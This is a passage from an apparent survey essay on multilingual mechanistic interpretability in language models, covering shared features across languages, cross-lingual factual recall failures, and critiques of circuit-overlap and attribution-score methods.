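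Bayazit and colleagues also found that the language detected depends on the method. They applied several methods to the same activations, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The logit lens detected a lot of English. A method that compares a vector with the typical activations for each language detected less English and more of the language of the task. A version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer also detected more of the language of the task, but they suspect that the correction partly pulls the result towards the model's final output. These results do not contradict each other, because a vector can be closest to an English word and still lie among typical French activations. None of the methods changes the computation, so they can't show that the model needs an English step.

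Lindsey and colleagues take the intermediate position that Claude 3.5 Haiku's middle layers use multilingual features, but that English is the default output. The shared features for "large" connect more directly to the English word than to its equivalents in other languages, which rely more on extra features that select a word in that language. This agrees with Lasnier and colleagues' finding that Gemma kept writing English after they removed its language heads.

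Successful exchanges cannot show whether a model turns words into neutral concepts or into something like their English equivalents. The German and Dutch words for "book" would be interchangeable whether the model turned both into a neutral concept or into something like English "book", and in both cases the two languages would share the circuits after that point.

### Training models without English

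Leaving English out of the training data is one way to test whether other languages need it to converge. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small 12-layer models on mixtures in which English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese shared the rest equally. They trained another model on those four languages alone, at 25% each.

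They then trained cross-layer transcoders and gave each feature a multilingual score, based on how evenly its activity is spread over the five languages. If p_l is the proportion of the sequences activating the feature that are in language l, the score is

H = −Σ p_l · log p_l / log 5

A feature active only in French scores 0, one equally active in French and German scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1.

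In every 12-layer model, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. The model without English followed the same curve, peaking at layers 5 and 6. The curve was flat in models with only four layers, so models may need a certain depth to develop this structure.

Languages can therefore share features without English. Models trained mostly on English may still lean towards it, as Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge. The score measures only activity, so the curve does not show that French and Arabic values are interchangeable in the model without English.

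Harrasse and colleagues offer evidence that more English in the training data makes the features of other languages overlap more with those of English, but their figures cannot be right under their own definition. They report that 77% of the features specific to another language were also specific to English when English made up 20% of the data, and 84% when it made up 90%. A feature counts as specific to French if at least half of the sequences that activate it are French. The overlap should therefore be close to zero, because a feature could be specific to both French and English only if exactly half of its sequences were French and half English.

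#### Changing the language features in the last layers

Harrasse and colleagues also found a few features in the late layers that are active on 50–100% of the tokens in one language. They set the original language's features to zero and added another language's, using values from a translation of the prompt. The right word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but to make it the top prediction, they usually had to change other features too or try several intervention strengths. These features influence the output language but don't control it alone. The dominant language in the training data had fewer of them, which again suggests that a model needs less signal to write in its default language.

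In another intervention, the researchers tried to correct a wrong answer in Arabic. The model trained on 90% English failed when asked in Arabic for the opposite of "men", and its attribution graph lacked a group of features for men and women that appeared in most of the other languages. When the researchers added these features and suppressed those that copy "men" from the prompt, the model gave the right answer. This is consistent with Arabic text failing to activate a circuit that the other languages use. But the researchers tried intervention strengths from 1 to 30 to find the one that worked best, and a strong enough push towards "women" might produce that word without repairing the circuit.

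### Do features that look more alike exchange better?

Bogdanov and Huang tested directly whether similar activations can be exchanged between languages. They gave five models 250 school-level maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and recorded the residual stream while the models reasoned. In each model, they chose a range of layers where the languages had high CKA, the score that compares how the same items relate to each other in two sets of activations. The ranges contained 78 layers in total.

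At each layer they trained two sparse autoencoders. The ordinary one learned only to reconstruct activations. The other also had to give similar features to activations from the same problem, whatever the language. For each activation i, its extra loss was

−log (Σ_same e^{s_ij} / Σ_all e^{s_ij})

where s_ij is the cosine similarity between the features of activations i and j, divided by 0.1. The upper sum covers other activations from the same problem, and the lower sum covers all other activations in the batch. The loss is small when activations from the same problem are much more alike than the rest.

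They then exchanged values between languages. To patch German values into an English solution of the same problem, for example, they:

1. Took the English and German activations at the same layer and the same distance from the end of the reasoning, and converted both into features.
2. Found the set S of features active in both.
3. Gave the features in S their German values and left all the others at their English values.
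4. Converted the result back into an activation, and added whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce of the English original.
5. Ran the rest of the model and compared its prediction at the end of the reasoning with the original one.

If p is the original probability of each possible next token t and q is its probability after the patch, the disturbance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

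KL = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

which is 0 when nothing has changed. Bogdanov and Huang subtract the disturbance from a patch within the same language, which is practically zero, and divide by the number of features exchanged:

KL per feature = (KL_cross − KL_same) / |S|

A lower value means the features are more interchangeable. The table compares the two autoencoders. Its last column multiplies each layer's score by the number of features exchanged to recover the total disturbance.

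| Model | Gain in CKA | KL per feature fell | Total KL fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.19 | 11 of 11 layers | 9 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.23 | 14 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.57 | 7 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | +0.24 | 7 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.33 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Training the features to look alike raised CKA at nearly every layer, but it made them more interchangeable in only half of the 78 layers. Llama had the largest gains in CKA, yet its features became more interchangeable in fewer than half of its layers. This is good evidence that making features more similar doesn't guarantee that they become more interchangeable.

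The same thing happens in Gemma without the special training. With the ordinary autoencoder, two languages shared about 90% of their active features, yet exchanging the values of these features between languages changed the model's top prediction 18–63% of the time, depending on the layer. In the one Gemma layer where Bogdanov and Huang ran controls, values from a different problem caused slightly less disturbance than values from the same problem in another language (0.0081 per feature, against 0.0088). Shuffling the values among the features caused about seven times as much disturbance. The shared features in that layer seem to hold information the model uses, but little that is specific to the problem. Across all the controls, values from a different problem caused more disturbance than values from the same problem in another language in 12 of 14 tests, and shuffled values did so in 13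 of 14.

Bogdanov and Huang suggest that the special training helps when two languages already share a moderate number of features. It succeeded in 20 of the 24 layers where the ordinary autoencoder showed 15–60% sharing. But all 20 are in the Qwen models and the other four are in Phi, so the pattern may reflect only a difference between model families.

#### How far to trust the KL scores

Dividing KL by the number of features can make an unchanged result look like an improvement. In Llama's last layer, KL per feature fell from 0.0126 to 0.0030, but the patch exchanged about 22 features instead of 5, and total KL was 0.066 both times. The total isn't a fair measure either, since exchanging more features would normally disturb the output more. The Qwen result is the best supported, because total KL also fell in 19 of its 25 layers.

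Even in Qwen, some of the improvement may come from poorer reconstruction. Step 4 restores everything the autoencoder fails to reproduce, so a worse autoencoder leaves more of the original activation in place. In Qwen3-1.7B, KL per feature fell most steeply at layers 16 and 19, where the specially trained autoencoder's reconstruction error was 3.2 and 4.2 times that of the ordinary one.

Bogdanov and Huang also trained the autoencoders on standardised activations but did most of the patching on raw ones, which are on a different scale. When they repeated the patching on standardised activations in six layers, the result reversed in three of them, all in Llama or Phi, and held in both Qwen layers. The check produced no usable patches in Gemma, so Gemma's 0 of 16 comes only from raw activations.

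The patching matches features by index, so feature 500 in German replaces feature 500 in English. Both features have the same direction because the two languages share an autoencoder. But if German and English store the same information in different features, the patch doesn't transfer it. In Llama, the ordinary autoencoder gave only five to eight features out of 128 to exchange. Because both runs solve the same problem, a feature that has no effect on the next token would count as perfectly interchangeable.

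The features shared by the most languages were also not obviously about mathematics. Many respond to the word that introduces the answer, such as German "ist" or Spanish "es" (both "is"), or to the full stop after it. The results may therefore reflect how a model moves from reasoning to an answer more than how it calculates.

Bogdanov and Huang kept only the problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages. That left 202 of the 250 problems for Qwen3-4B, 151 for Qwen3-1.7B, 137 for Gemma, 63 for Phi and 60 for Llama. They set most of these aside for training, which left nine problems for the Llama results. The filter makes the runs easier to compare, but it removes every problem that a model can solve in English but not in Chinese, and those are the problems where a failure to share features would matter most.

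## Factual questions that a model answers in one language and fails in another

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks that a model can do in every language tested. If languages share components, why would a model answer a question correctly in one language and fail in another? In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) tested models on 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages. The models often failed to recall in one language a fact that they could recall correctly in another.

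The model may have stored the fact separately for each language, with the Italian copy missing, or it may have stored the fact once but be unable to reach it from Italian. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), a detour through another language raised average accuracy on hard questions in 12 languages from 38.4% to 44.6%. Combining several detours raised it to 50.6%, though some of that further gain may come from having more attempts. These results fit both explanations, because a detour through English would also reach a fact stored only in English.

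### From a landmark to a capital

To answer "What is the capital of the country where the Taj Mahal stands?", a model has to identify India, which researchers call the bridge entity, and then New Delhi. Naming the city it associates with the landmark would be wrong, because the Taj Mahal is in Agra. The table shows how the model might work out the answer in Italian, and what could go wrong.

| What the model has to do | Possible failure |
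|---|---|
| Recognise the landmark from its name | The name is unfamiliar in that spelling or script |
| Retrieve India | It retrieves another country |
| Carry India to the last token | A head reads from the wrong place |
| Retrieve the capital of India | It retrieves Mumbai |
| Write "Nuova Delhi" | It writes the English name or another city |

There is some evidence for failures at several of these points. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models rarely answer consistently when they fail to match the subject's name across languages, and that adding the English name to the question improves recall. *PolyFact* (2026) describes models that find the right answer but give it in English. Models can also fail to combine facts that they don't need to recall. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models were given the necessary facts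 in documents but mostly did worse when a document was in a different language from the question.

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, estimated at which layers each stage happens for questions that need only one fact. They compared last-token activations across languages for the same fact, for different facts of the same kind (two capitals) and for facts of different kinds (a capital and an official language). In Llama 2 7B, activations for different kinds of fact began to diverge around layer 9, which suggests that the model was processing the kind of fact requested. Activations for different capitals diverged from about layer 12, as the model retrieved the answer. Around layer 28, even activations for the same fact diverged, as the model prepared to write in a particular language.

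They then used the logit lens on questions that the model answered correctly in English but not in another language. On average, the correct answer rose in the ranking in the middle layers, but a wrong answer overtook it in the late layers. This suggests that the model retrieved the fact but failed to express it.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, applied the same lens to Llama-3.2-3B and got a different result. The correct English answer emerged in only 21.7% of failures, and in the rest the model never seemed to reach it. But the two studies selected different failures. Lu and colleagues counted every wrong answer, including answers about facts the model may not have learned in any language. Wang and colleagues kept only failures where the English answer was right, and their averages could hide many questions on which the model failed earlier.

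### Shared neurons and misdirected heads

In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B on two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Anna Faris?" The model answered "Washington" in English and "Toronto" in Italian. They conclude that facts are stored in neurons shared by all languages, and they attribute the errors to a common set of heads that carry information between the two steps badly in weaker languages.

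They found these components with attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the result of activation patching. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* used the same method to find translation heads. Here they compared a run that produced the right answer with one that didn't. A neuron or head scores highly if replacing its value in the failed run with its value from the successful run is estimated to close much of the gap in logit difference between the two.

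Sun and colleagues repeated the calculation to see which earlier components feed into the ones they had already found. For each important head, they also identified the token whose attention weight mattered most and traced what made the head attend to it.

Seven of the ten highest-scoring heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. Removing 50 of the neurons or 40 of the heads cut accuracy from about 87% to nearly zero, while removing random ones had little effect. This is good evidence that the model needs these components for questions it can answer. But the researchers plotted one accuracy curve rather than one for each language, so the test doesn't show whether the heads are equally necessary in Arabic and English.

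The evidence for bad routing is weaker. In the Anna Faris example, one head attends to information about America when the prompt is in English and about Canada when it is in Italian. When Sun and colleagues amplified the "America" neurons tenfold and suppressed the "Canada" neurons, the Italian answer became "Washington". So the later layers can use the "America" neurons in Italian too, but an intervention this strong might produce "Washington" regardless of what caused the original error. Choosing the wrong country also can't fully explain the original answer, "Toronto", because Canada's capital is Ottawa.

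### Heads that link the two facts

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, separated failures to combine facts from failures to recall them in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They kept a question only if the model could answer both halves, such as "In which country is the Taj Mahal?" and "What is the capital of India?", in the language being tested. To exclude lucky guesses, they also required the model to fail when they left out the landmark or asked simply for "the capital of the Taj Mahal". They wrote the subject's name in English in every language, so unfamiliar spellings could not cause the failures.

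In their counts, Llama found combining facts almost as hard in English as in the other languages, which casts doubt on the idea that bad routing mainly affects weaker languages. When it knew both facts, it answered the full question correctly 35% of the time in English and Korean, 33% in Spanish and Japanese, and 30% in Chinese. Qwen did better in English, at 41%, than in the other languages, at 25–33%. These comparisons are rough because the questions that passed the filter differ between languages.

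#### Profiles of attention and feed-forward layers

Kim and colleagues also patched the last token from one language into another, one layer at a time, and used KL divergence to measure how much the output changed. For feed-forward layers, the change followed nearly the same pattern from layer to layer across the 20 language directions, with an average correlation of 0.989 in Llama and 0.936 in Qwen. The patterns for attention layers differed more. Kim and colleagues see this as consistent with feed-forward layers storing facts in a form common to all languages.

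But the similarity disappears when the measure is the change in the top answer's logit. The feed-forward correlations fall to 0.02 and 0.13, below those for attention (0.18 and 0.34). KL divergence measures how much a patch disturbs the output, not whether it favours the right answer. All the feed-forward KL curves start near zero, climb after about layer 60 and jump at the last layer, and this shared shape is enough to produce a high correlation. The profiles show that these patches disturb the output at similar depths, which is much weaker than showing the layers store the same facts.

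#### General and language-specific heads

To find heads that carry the bridge entity, Kim and colleagues scored each head's importance with the gradient method of Liu and colleagues and computed

score = z(first half) + z(full question) − z(second half)

where z puts the importance scores for each kind of question on the same scale. A head scores highly if it matters when the model has to work out "India", but not when the question already names India.

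Heads that ranked near the top in all five languages became candidates for the general set. The researchers then removed these candidates and chose language-specific heads from the rest, so the method guaranteed that the two sets would not overlap.

Qwen's language-specific sets for Korean and Chinese overlap far more than chance predicts, even though Kim and colleagues had already set aside the most widely shared heads. The two sets contain 87 and 38 of the model's 5,120 heads, and their Jaccard similarity of 0.097 means that they share 11. Two random sets of these sizes would share fewer than one on average. Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe the language-specific sets as almost mutually exclusive, with an average similarity of 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen.

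They then replaced the heads' outputs with averages while the models answered questions they normally got right. The table shows how much the negative log-likelihood of the right answer rose, as a range across Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. A rise means the model gave the right answer a lower probability. The random heads came from the same layers.

| Heads removed | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
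| General | 1.68 to 2.07 | 0.84 to 1.15 |
| Same number of random heads | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| The language's own | 0.08 to 0.33 | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| Same number of random heads | 0.01 to 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.02 |

In Korean, removing Llama's 70 general heads lowered the typical probability of the right answer from 49% to 6%. This is strong evidence that the same heads are necessary in all four languages. The heads may also do more than carry the bridge entity, since Kim and colleagues did not repeat the ablation on the one-step questions. They also removed each language-specific set only in its own language. Removing the Korean heads while the model answers in Spanish would test whether they are specific to Korean.

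### What a successful repair proves

If a few heads route information badly, training only those heads should help. Sun and colleagues trained the 40 highest-scoring heads on 2,000 Japanese questions and tested the model in eight languages.

| What they trained | Japanese | English | Average of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.99% | 23.02% | 15.34% |
| 40 highest-scoring heads | 20.28% | 27.41% | 18.64% |
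| 100 lowest-scoring heads | 17.05% | 26.67% | 17.58% |
| The whole model | 22.35% | 12.30% | 15.17% |

Training the important heads raised average accuracy by 3.3 points, but training the least important ones raised it by 2.2. So about two thirds of the gain didn't depend on choosing the heads the analysis had identified. In the seven languages other than Japanese, the gains were 2.3 and 1.5 points.

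English also improved by 4.4 points, although it was supposed to be the language with good routing. The gap between English and the average of the other languages widened from 8.8 to 10.0 points. The model seems to have partly learned how to answer two-step questions in general, rather than having a fault in its weaker languages corrected.

Sun and colleagues also trained the 40 heads on each of the seven non-English languages separately, and each time accuracy rose in all seven. Training on Arabic raised accuracy more in Vietnamese (5.6 points) than in Arabic (3.7). They take this transfer as strong evidence that training repairs a shared mechanism. But training the low-scoring heads on Japanese also raised accuracy in every language, so transfer alone does not identify the mechanism.

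Head training did preserve the model's other abilities better. Average accuracy on 12 tests of those abilities fell by 0.85 points after head training and by 24.6 points after training the whole model. Some of the larger loss may reflect a failure to give answers in the expected form, since accuracy on one English multiple-choice test fell from 74.7% to 6.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

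#### Editing and recruitment

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues, 2026) offers a clearer test of what training a circuit proves, although its main task was classifying text as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers found a circuit of heads in Indonesian, then trained those heads and the model's rescaling weights on 25 to 100 examples in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese or Minangkabau. As a control, they trained the same number of random heads from outside the circuit.

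| Llama-3.2-3B | Circuit heads | Random other heads |
|---|---|---|
| Relative loss of Indonesian accuracy when removed | 53.9% | 4.3% |
| Average accuracy in the four languages after training | 58.68% | 58.70% |

The untrained model scored 30.12%, so both kinds of training helped a lot. The model barely relied on the random heads for the original task, yet training them worked just as well. Nur'aini and colleagues distinguish editing, where training adjusts a mechanism the model already uses, from recruitment, where training gives other components a new function, and better performance could come from either.

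In a smaller Llama model, training the circuit preserved more accuracy on related tasks. In the 3B model, training the circuit was better for recognising emotions but slightly worse for classifying topics. The choice of heads to train may therefore affect performance on other tasks, even when it doesn't affect how well the model learns the new one.

#### Repairs without training

Without changing any weights, Kim and colleagues doubled the output of the general heads on questions that a model had answered correctly in English but not in another language. This corrected 37–52% of the failures in Llama and 12–35% in Qwen, compared with averages of 10% and 5% when they doubled the output of random heads. However, it also caused Llama to get about 10% of its previously correct answers wrong, and Qwen about 13%.

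Kim and colleagues attribute these failures to heads that contribute too little, but the size of the heads' outputs differed by only about 1% between failed and successful runs. Doubling the outputs still helped. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the heads may instead have been sending the wrong information, and comparing the directions of their outputs could help settle this.

Lu and colleagues raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by an average of 19 points by adding two vectors to its activations. One was the difference between the model's average activations when translating a word and when recalling a fact. The other was its average activation on prompts that included five examples. Each vector was the same for every language and topic. A fixed vector cannot supply the answer to each new question, so the model must already have had much of the necessary information. A gain from training on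 thousands of questions is weaker evidence of this, because training can add information.

Neither kind of repair shows that the component caused the original failure. For the Taj Mahal question, researchers could test this by patching the suspected head's output from the successful English run into the failed Italian run. As controls, they should patch in the same head's output from an English question about another country, and repeat the procedure with other heads. If the head had failed to carry "India", its output from the English Taj Mahal question should correct the answer much more often than the controls do.

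### Whether models store each fact once

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used failures in some languages to find the components that a model depends on to recall a fact. They studied two models whose feed-forward layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. For each question, they looked for experts that the model used more in languages where it answered correctly than in languages where it failed.

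Disabling the experts identified for a question, about 20 of roughly 6,000, made 48.0% of the correct answers wrong in GLM-4.5-Air and 35.5% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. GLM could no longer answer 69 of the 381 questions correctly in any language. Disabling random experts made only 5.0% and 4.4% of the correct answers wrong, and disabling the experts identified for a different question made about 7% wrong. A model therefore often depends on the same experts for a particular fact across the languages in which it answers correctly.

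This supports the idea that languages share access to facts, but the experts may help retrieve a fact without storing it. Bandarkar and colleagues made the model use these experts more often, but its answers did not improve. They suggest that the experts need information that the model's earlier layers did not provide. If so, an earlier failure could have caused the difference in routing, rather than the other way around.

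Studies that edit facts seem to suggest, by contrast, that models store a fact separately for each language. *CLM-Bench* (2026) reports that edits to the same fact in different languages change the model in nearly unrelated directions, and draws this conclusion from the result. But each edit trains the model to produce an answer in a particular language. Edits for "Rome" and its Chinese equivalent could differ because the output words differ, even if the model stores the fact once.

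Verma and colleagues examined why edits made in English have less effect in other languages. An edit that changes a layer's output by a vector r on an English question changes it by α · r on the same question in another language, where α depends on how similarly the layer represents the two questions. With one editing method, α averaged 0.21 for German but only 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu, so the edit hardly affected the layer's output in those two languages.

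The direction was also wrong, because most of the change needed for an edit made directly in the other language was at right angles to r. Strengthening the English edit therefore could not supply it. Verma and colleagues trained the model to represent the questions more similarly, which raised α to 0.86 for German and 0.62 for Hindi. Yet the share of successful edits fell from 73% to 61% in German and stayed at about 50% in Hindi. They caution that these results do not rule out shared representations, because the layer they edited may not be the one where the model retrieves the fact.

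## How far overlap and importance scores can be trusted

Suppose researchers rank a model's 400 attention heads by their importance for agreement in English, do the same for Spanish, and find that the two top-20 lists share eight heads. To judge whether eight is a lot, they need to know how many heads the lists would share even if the two languages used different circuits for agreement.

Two lists of 20 heads, each drawn at random from the same 400, would share one head on average (20 × 20 / 400). They would share four or more only about 1.3% of the time, so an overlap of eight looks impressive.

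But the heads on these lists are not random, because some heads are important for almost any text, such as those that attend to the previous token or copy earlier words. Suppose seven heads like this make the top 20 for every task in every language, and the other 13 places on each list are filled at random from the remaining 393 heads. Two lists would then share 7 + 13 × 13 / 393, or about 7.4 heads on average. Researchers would find an overlap of seven or eight even if the model had no head for agreement that works in both languages.

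### Circuits for unrelated tasks

Comparing different tasks gives a more realistic baseline. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six English tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included addition, science questions and the Susan-and-Mary task. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every attention head and feed-forward layer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept on at least half of its prompts.

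They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on every task. For a given task, they define

specificity gap = drop from removing its own circuit − average drop from removing another task's circuit

They repeated the analysis with individual feed-forward neurons, and used two scoring methods each time.

| Circuit made of | Specificity gap | Typical share of one prompt's circuit that is in the task circuit |
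|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward layers | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 89% and 78% |
| Single neurons | 29.4 and 26.8 points | 4% and 5% |

For circuits made of attention heads and whole layers, removing another task's circuit reduced performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. Yet for most tasks, these circuits passed the usual test of necessity, because removing them reduced performance more than removing random components of the same types. A circuit can therefore pass this test without being specific to one task. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more task-specific, but few of the same neurons appeared in the circuits for different prompts.

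The large overlap comes partly from counting whole layers as single components. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads but only 26 feed-forward layers, and with one scoring method, more than 90% of the components in its circuits were feed-forward layers. Two random sets of 20 of the 26 layers would share about 15 and have a Jaccard similarity of 0.63. Studies that compare only heads avoid this problem, but their circuits may still include general-purpose heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, three heads were in all six circuits. One gave 7.9 times as much attention to the start of the prompt as to the rest, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task.

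For languages, this means that the overlap between English and Spanish agreement circuits should exceed the overlap between circuits for agreement and some other task. Zhang and colleagues made a comparison of this kind when they set a correlation of 0.72 between languages against 0.48 between tasks. Researchers could adapt the specificity gap in the same way:

cross-language gap = drop in Spanish agreement after removing the English agreement circuit − drop in Spanish agreement after removing an English circuit for another task

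If the two drops are 40 and 37 points, only 3 points are specific to agreement. Boguraev and colleagues ran a similar control by applying a direction trained for one construction to two others.

Even if the gap were small, English and Spanish could both depend on the same general machinery, and Li and Subramani suggest that reusing such machinery may help models generalise. But researchers could not call it an agreement circuit, and changing it to correct agreement errors would probably affect other abilities too.

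### Features that recur but have no consistent effect

Sparse autoencoder features can pass a much stricter overlap test and still have little effect. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, searched Gemma 2 2B for features that start a translation. They used four settings: English to Chinese, Chinese to English, and Chinese to Japanese with instructions in either Chinese or English. Each search found between 42 and 83 features, and 22 appeared in all four. The autoencoders have about 16,000 features per layer, so chance would produce practically no four-way overlap.

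Nguyen and colleagues then doubled each feature's activation or set it to zero, and scored the translations with COMET, a model trained to judge translation quality. Only one of the 22 features behaved as expected in all four settings. Doubling it raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and setting it to zero lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9. The others either had small effects or helped in some settings and hurt in others.

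The researchers repeated the experiment in Gemma 3 4B and again found 22 recurring features, one of which stood out. However, six of the others also had the expected sign in all eight tests, though their effects were smaller. The conclusion that only one feature matters therefore depends on how large an effect must be to count.

Another feature in Gemma 3 shows why necessity alone can mislead. Removing it lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, more than removing any other feature, but doubling it also made translations worse. The model may need this feature at its normal level to write any coherent text, not just translations.

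The standout features worked across languages. Doubling the feature improved the score in all 23 combinations of source, target and instruction language for Gemma 2, and in 22 of them for Gemma 3. The combinations included Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. Some sharing across languages is therefore real, but counting recurring features greatly overstated how much of it affects translation.

### Running the same search twice

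Low overlap can be just as misleading, because two searches for the same circuit rarely return the same connections. Makou and colleagues ran three searches for each group of words in their copying task, so the overlap between searches within a group provides a baseline for comparing different groups. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity between circuits.

| Model | Two searches with the same word group | Different word groups |
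|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In the largest model, the overlap was low even when the words were equally common. If researchers found an overlap of 0.37 between its English and Spanish circuits, they would need to compare two English searches before attributing the mismatch to language.

Circuit size also affects the overlap score. If two random circuits each keep a fraction p of the connections, their expected Jaccard similarity is about p / (2 − p). That is 0.18 for circuits with 31% of the connections, as in Pythia-70m, but only 0.014 for circuits with 2.8%, as in Pythia-1.4b. The same overlap is therefore much stronger evidence of sharing in the larger model.

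To find out whether the differences between circuits mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all conditions and added those found for only one word group. They then computed

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the word group itself

A value near 1 means that the extra connections help everywhere, and a value near 0 means that they help only where researchers found them. The value was between 0.81 and 0.97 in all five models, so connections that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words.

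To check that this test does not always give a high value, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two rules, copying an answer from the prompt and recalling it from a memorised table. The first token of the prompt indicated which rule to follow. Ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on feed-forward layers. The circuits for copying and recall had a Jaccard similarity of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches under one rule, and transfer efficiency was −0.06. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms.

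No one seems to have run this test on two languages. Researchers could add the connections found only in Spanish to those shared by both languages and check whether this also improves the model's English agreement.

Researchers would need to add only the selected connections, not everything the selected components send out. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the components in the common core, its accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Many multilingual studies compare whole heads, so they cannot show whether a head on both lists sends its output to the same places.

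### The same heads with different signals

A head on both lists may also receive different information in each language. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced what makes each head attend where it does. Before the softmax, the score that a head at token i gives to token j is

x_iᵀ · Ω · x_j

where x_i and x_j are the residual streams at the two tokens and Ω is a matrix fixed in training. The researchers split Ω into pairs of directions, and the output of each earlier component into its parts along those directions. They call each part a signal. They then removed the most influential signals one by one until the attention weight fell below a threshold. Repeating this for earlier heads produces a circuit for a single prompt, which they can compare with other circuits by the signals it contains.

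They applied the method to the Susan-and-Mary task in mGPT, a multilingual model, with prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by the template's name order and only then by language. The recipient comes second in one order, as in "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", and first in the other, which begins "Mary and Susan". An English circuit was therefore usually more like a French circuit for the same name order than like an English circuit for the other order.

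The model mostly used the same components for all four languages, but some signals were specific to one language. Circuits for more closely related languages were more alike. The distance between circuits correlated at 0.83 with syntactic distance and at 0.88 with distance in the family tree. These correlations are based on six pairs from only four languages, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern.

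If a study uses a different mix of templates in each language, a difference between templates can look like a difference between languages. This would happen if most English prompts named the recipient first and most Spanish prompts named the recipient second. Studies that match their templates can use the difference between two English templates as a baseline for the difference between English and Spanish.

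In GPT-2 Small, name order also changed what an important attention head responded to. When the recipient came second, four earlier heads marked that name with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". The later head used this signal to find the name and copy it to the output. When the recipient came first, it relied on more general cues about sentence structure. Comparing only which components were used would miss this difference, because the head is the same in both cases.

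Different signals may still be interchangeable, as different connections were in the copying task. To test whether the language-specific signals reflect separate mechanisms, researchers would have to insert an English signal into a Spanish prompt and check whether the head still attends to the right name.

### Overlap compared with faithfulness

Even a very high overlap between two circuits does not guarantee that both work. Suppose an agreement circuit has ten components, each dependent on the output of the one before. A second circuit with nine of the ten has a Jaccard similarity of 0.9 with the first. But if the missing component is the one that reads the noun "keys", the second circuit has no information about grammatical number, and its faithfulness is zero.

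*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compared two fast ways of finding circuits in GPT-2 Small, on six tasks that included subject-verb agreement. Both methods mostly recovered the components in reference circuits that researchers had found through direct interventions. Yet on many tasks, circuits from one method were more faithful, meaning that they reproduced the model's behaviour better, than circuits from the other. The paper concludes that measuring overlap cannot replace measuring faithfulness.

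The less faithful method estimates a component's importance from a slope at a single point. Liu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used much the same approach to rank heads in several languages. This estimate can fail. Suppose a head's output is 3 on the clean sentence and 0 on the corrupted one, and the model's score rises by 1 as this output goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Replacing 3 with 0 lowers the score by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the method estimates the head's importance as zero.

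The better method averages the slope over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. With five steps, the head's output would be 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, and the slope would be 1 at the first step and 0 at the other four. The average slope would be 0.2, so the estimate would be 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. This is still too low, but the method no longer misses the head.

Slopes also depend on how confident the model is, which often differs between languages. Suppose the model only has to choose between two verb forms, and the probability p it gives the right one is 0.99 in English and 0.70 in Spanish. If the loss is −log p, a small increase in the logit difference lowers the loss by about 1 − p times that increase. A head that contributes equally to the logit difference in both languages would therefore score 30 times as high in Spanish (0.30 / 0.01). Ranking the heads within each language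 removes a constant factor like this, but an average over many texts will still depend mostly on the texts where the model is least confident.

The choice of method can affect overlap more than the choice of task. In Li and Subramani's experiments, circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23, while circuits that one method found for two different tasks had 0.56. Researchers should therefore not compare an English circuit from one method with a Spanish circuit from another.

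### Triangulation

*Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) proposes a single rule for accepting a proposed circuit. The circuit must be necessary and sufficient, and must remain so across versions of an input that differ in language, script or style but have the same relevant meaning. Applying the rule to the agreement example would involve four kinds of intervention.

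| Intervention | Result required in each language |
|---|---|
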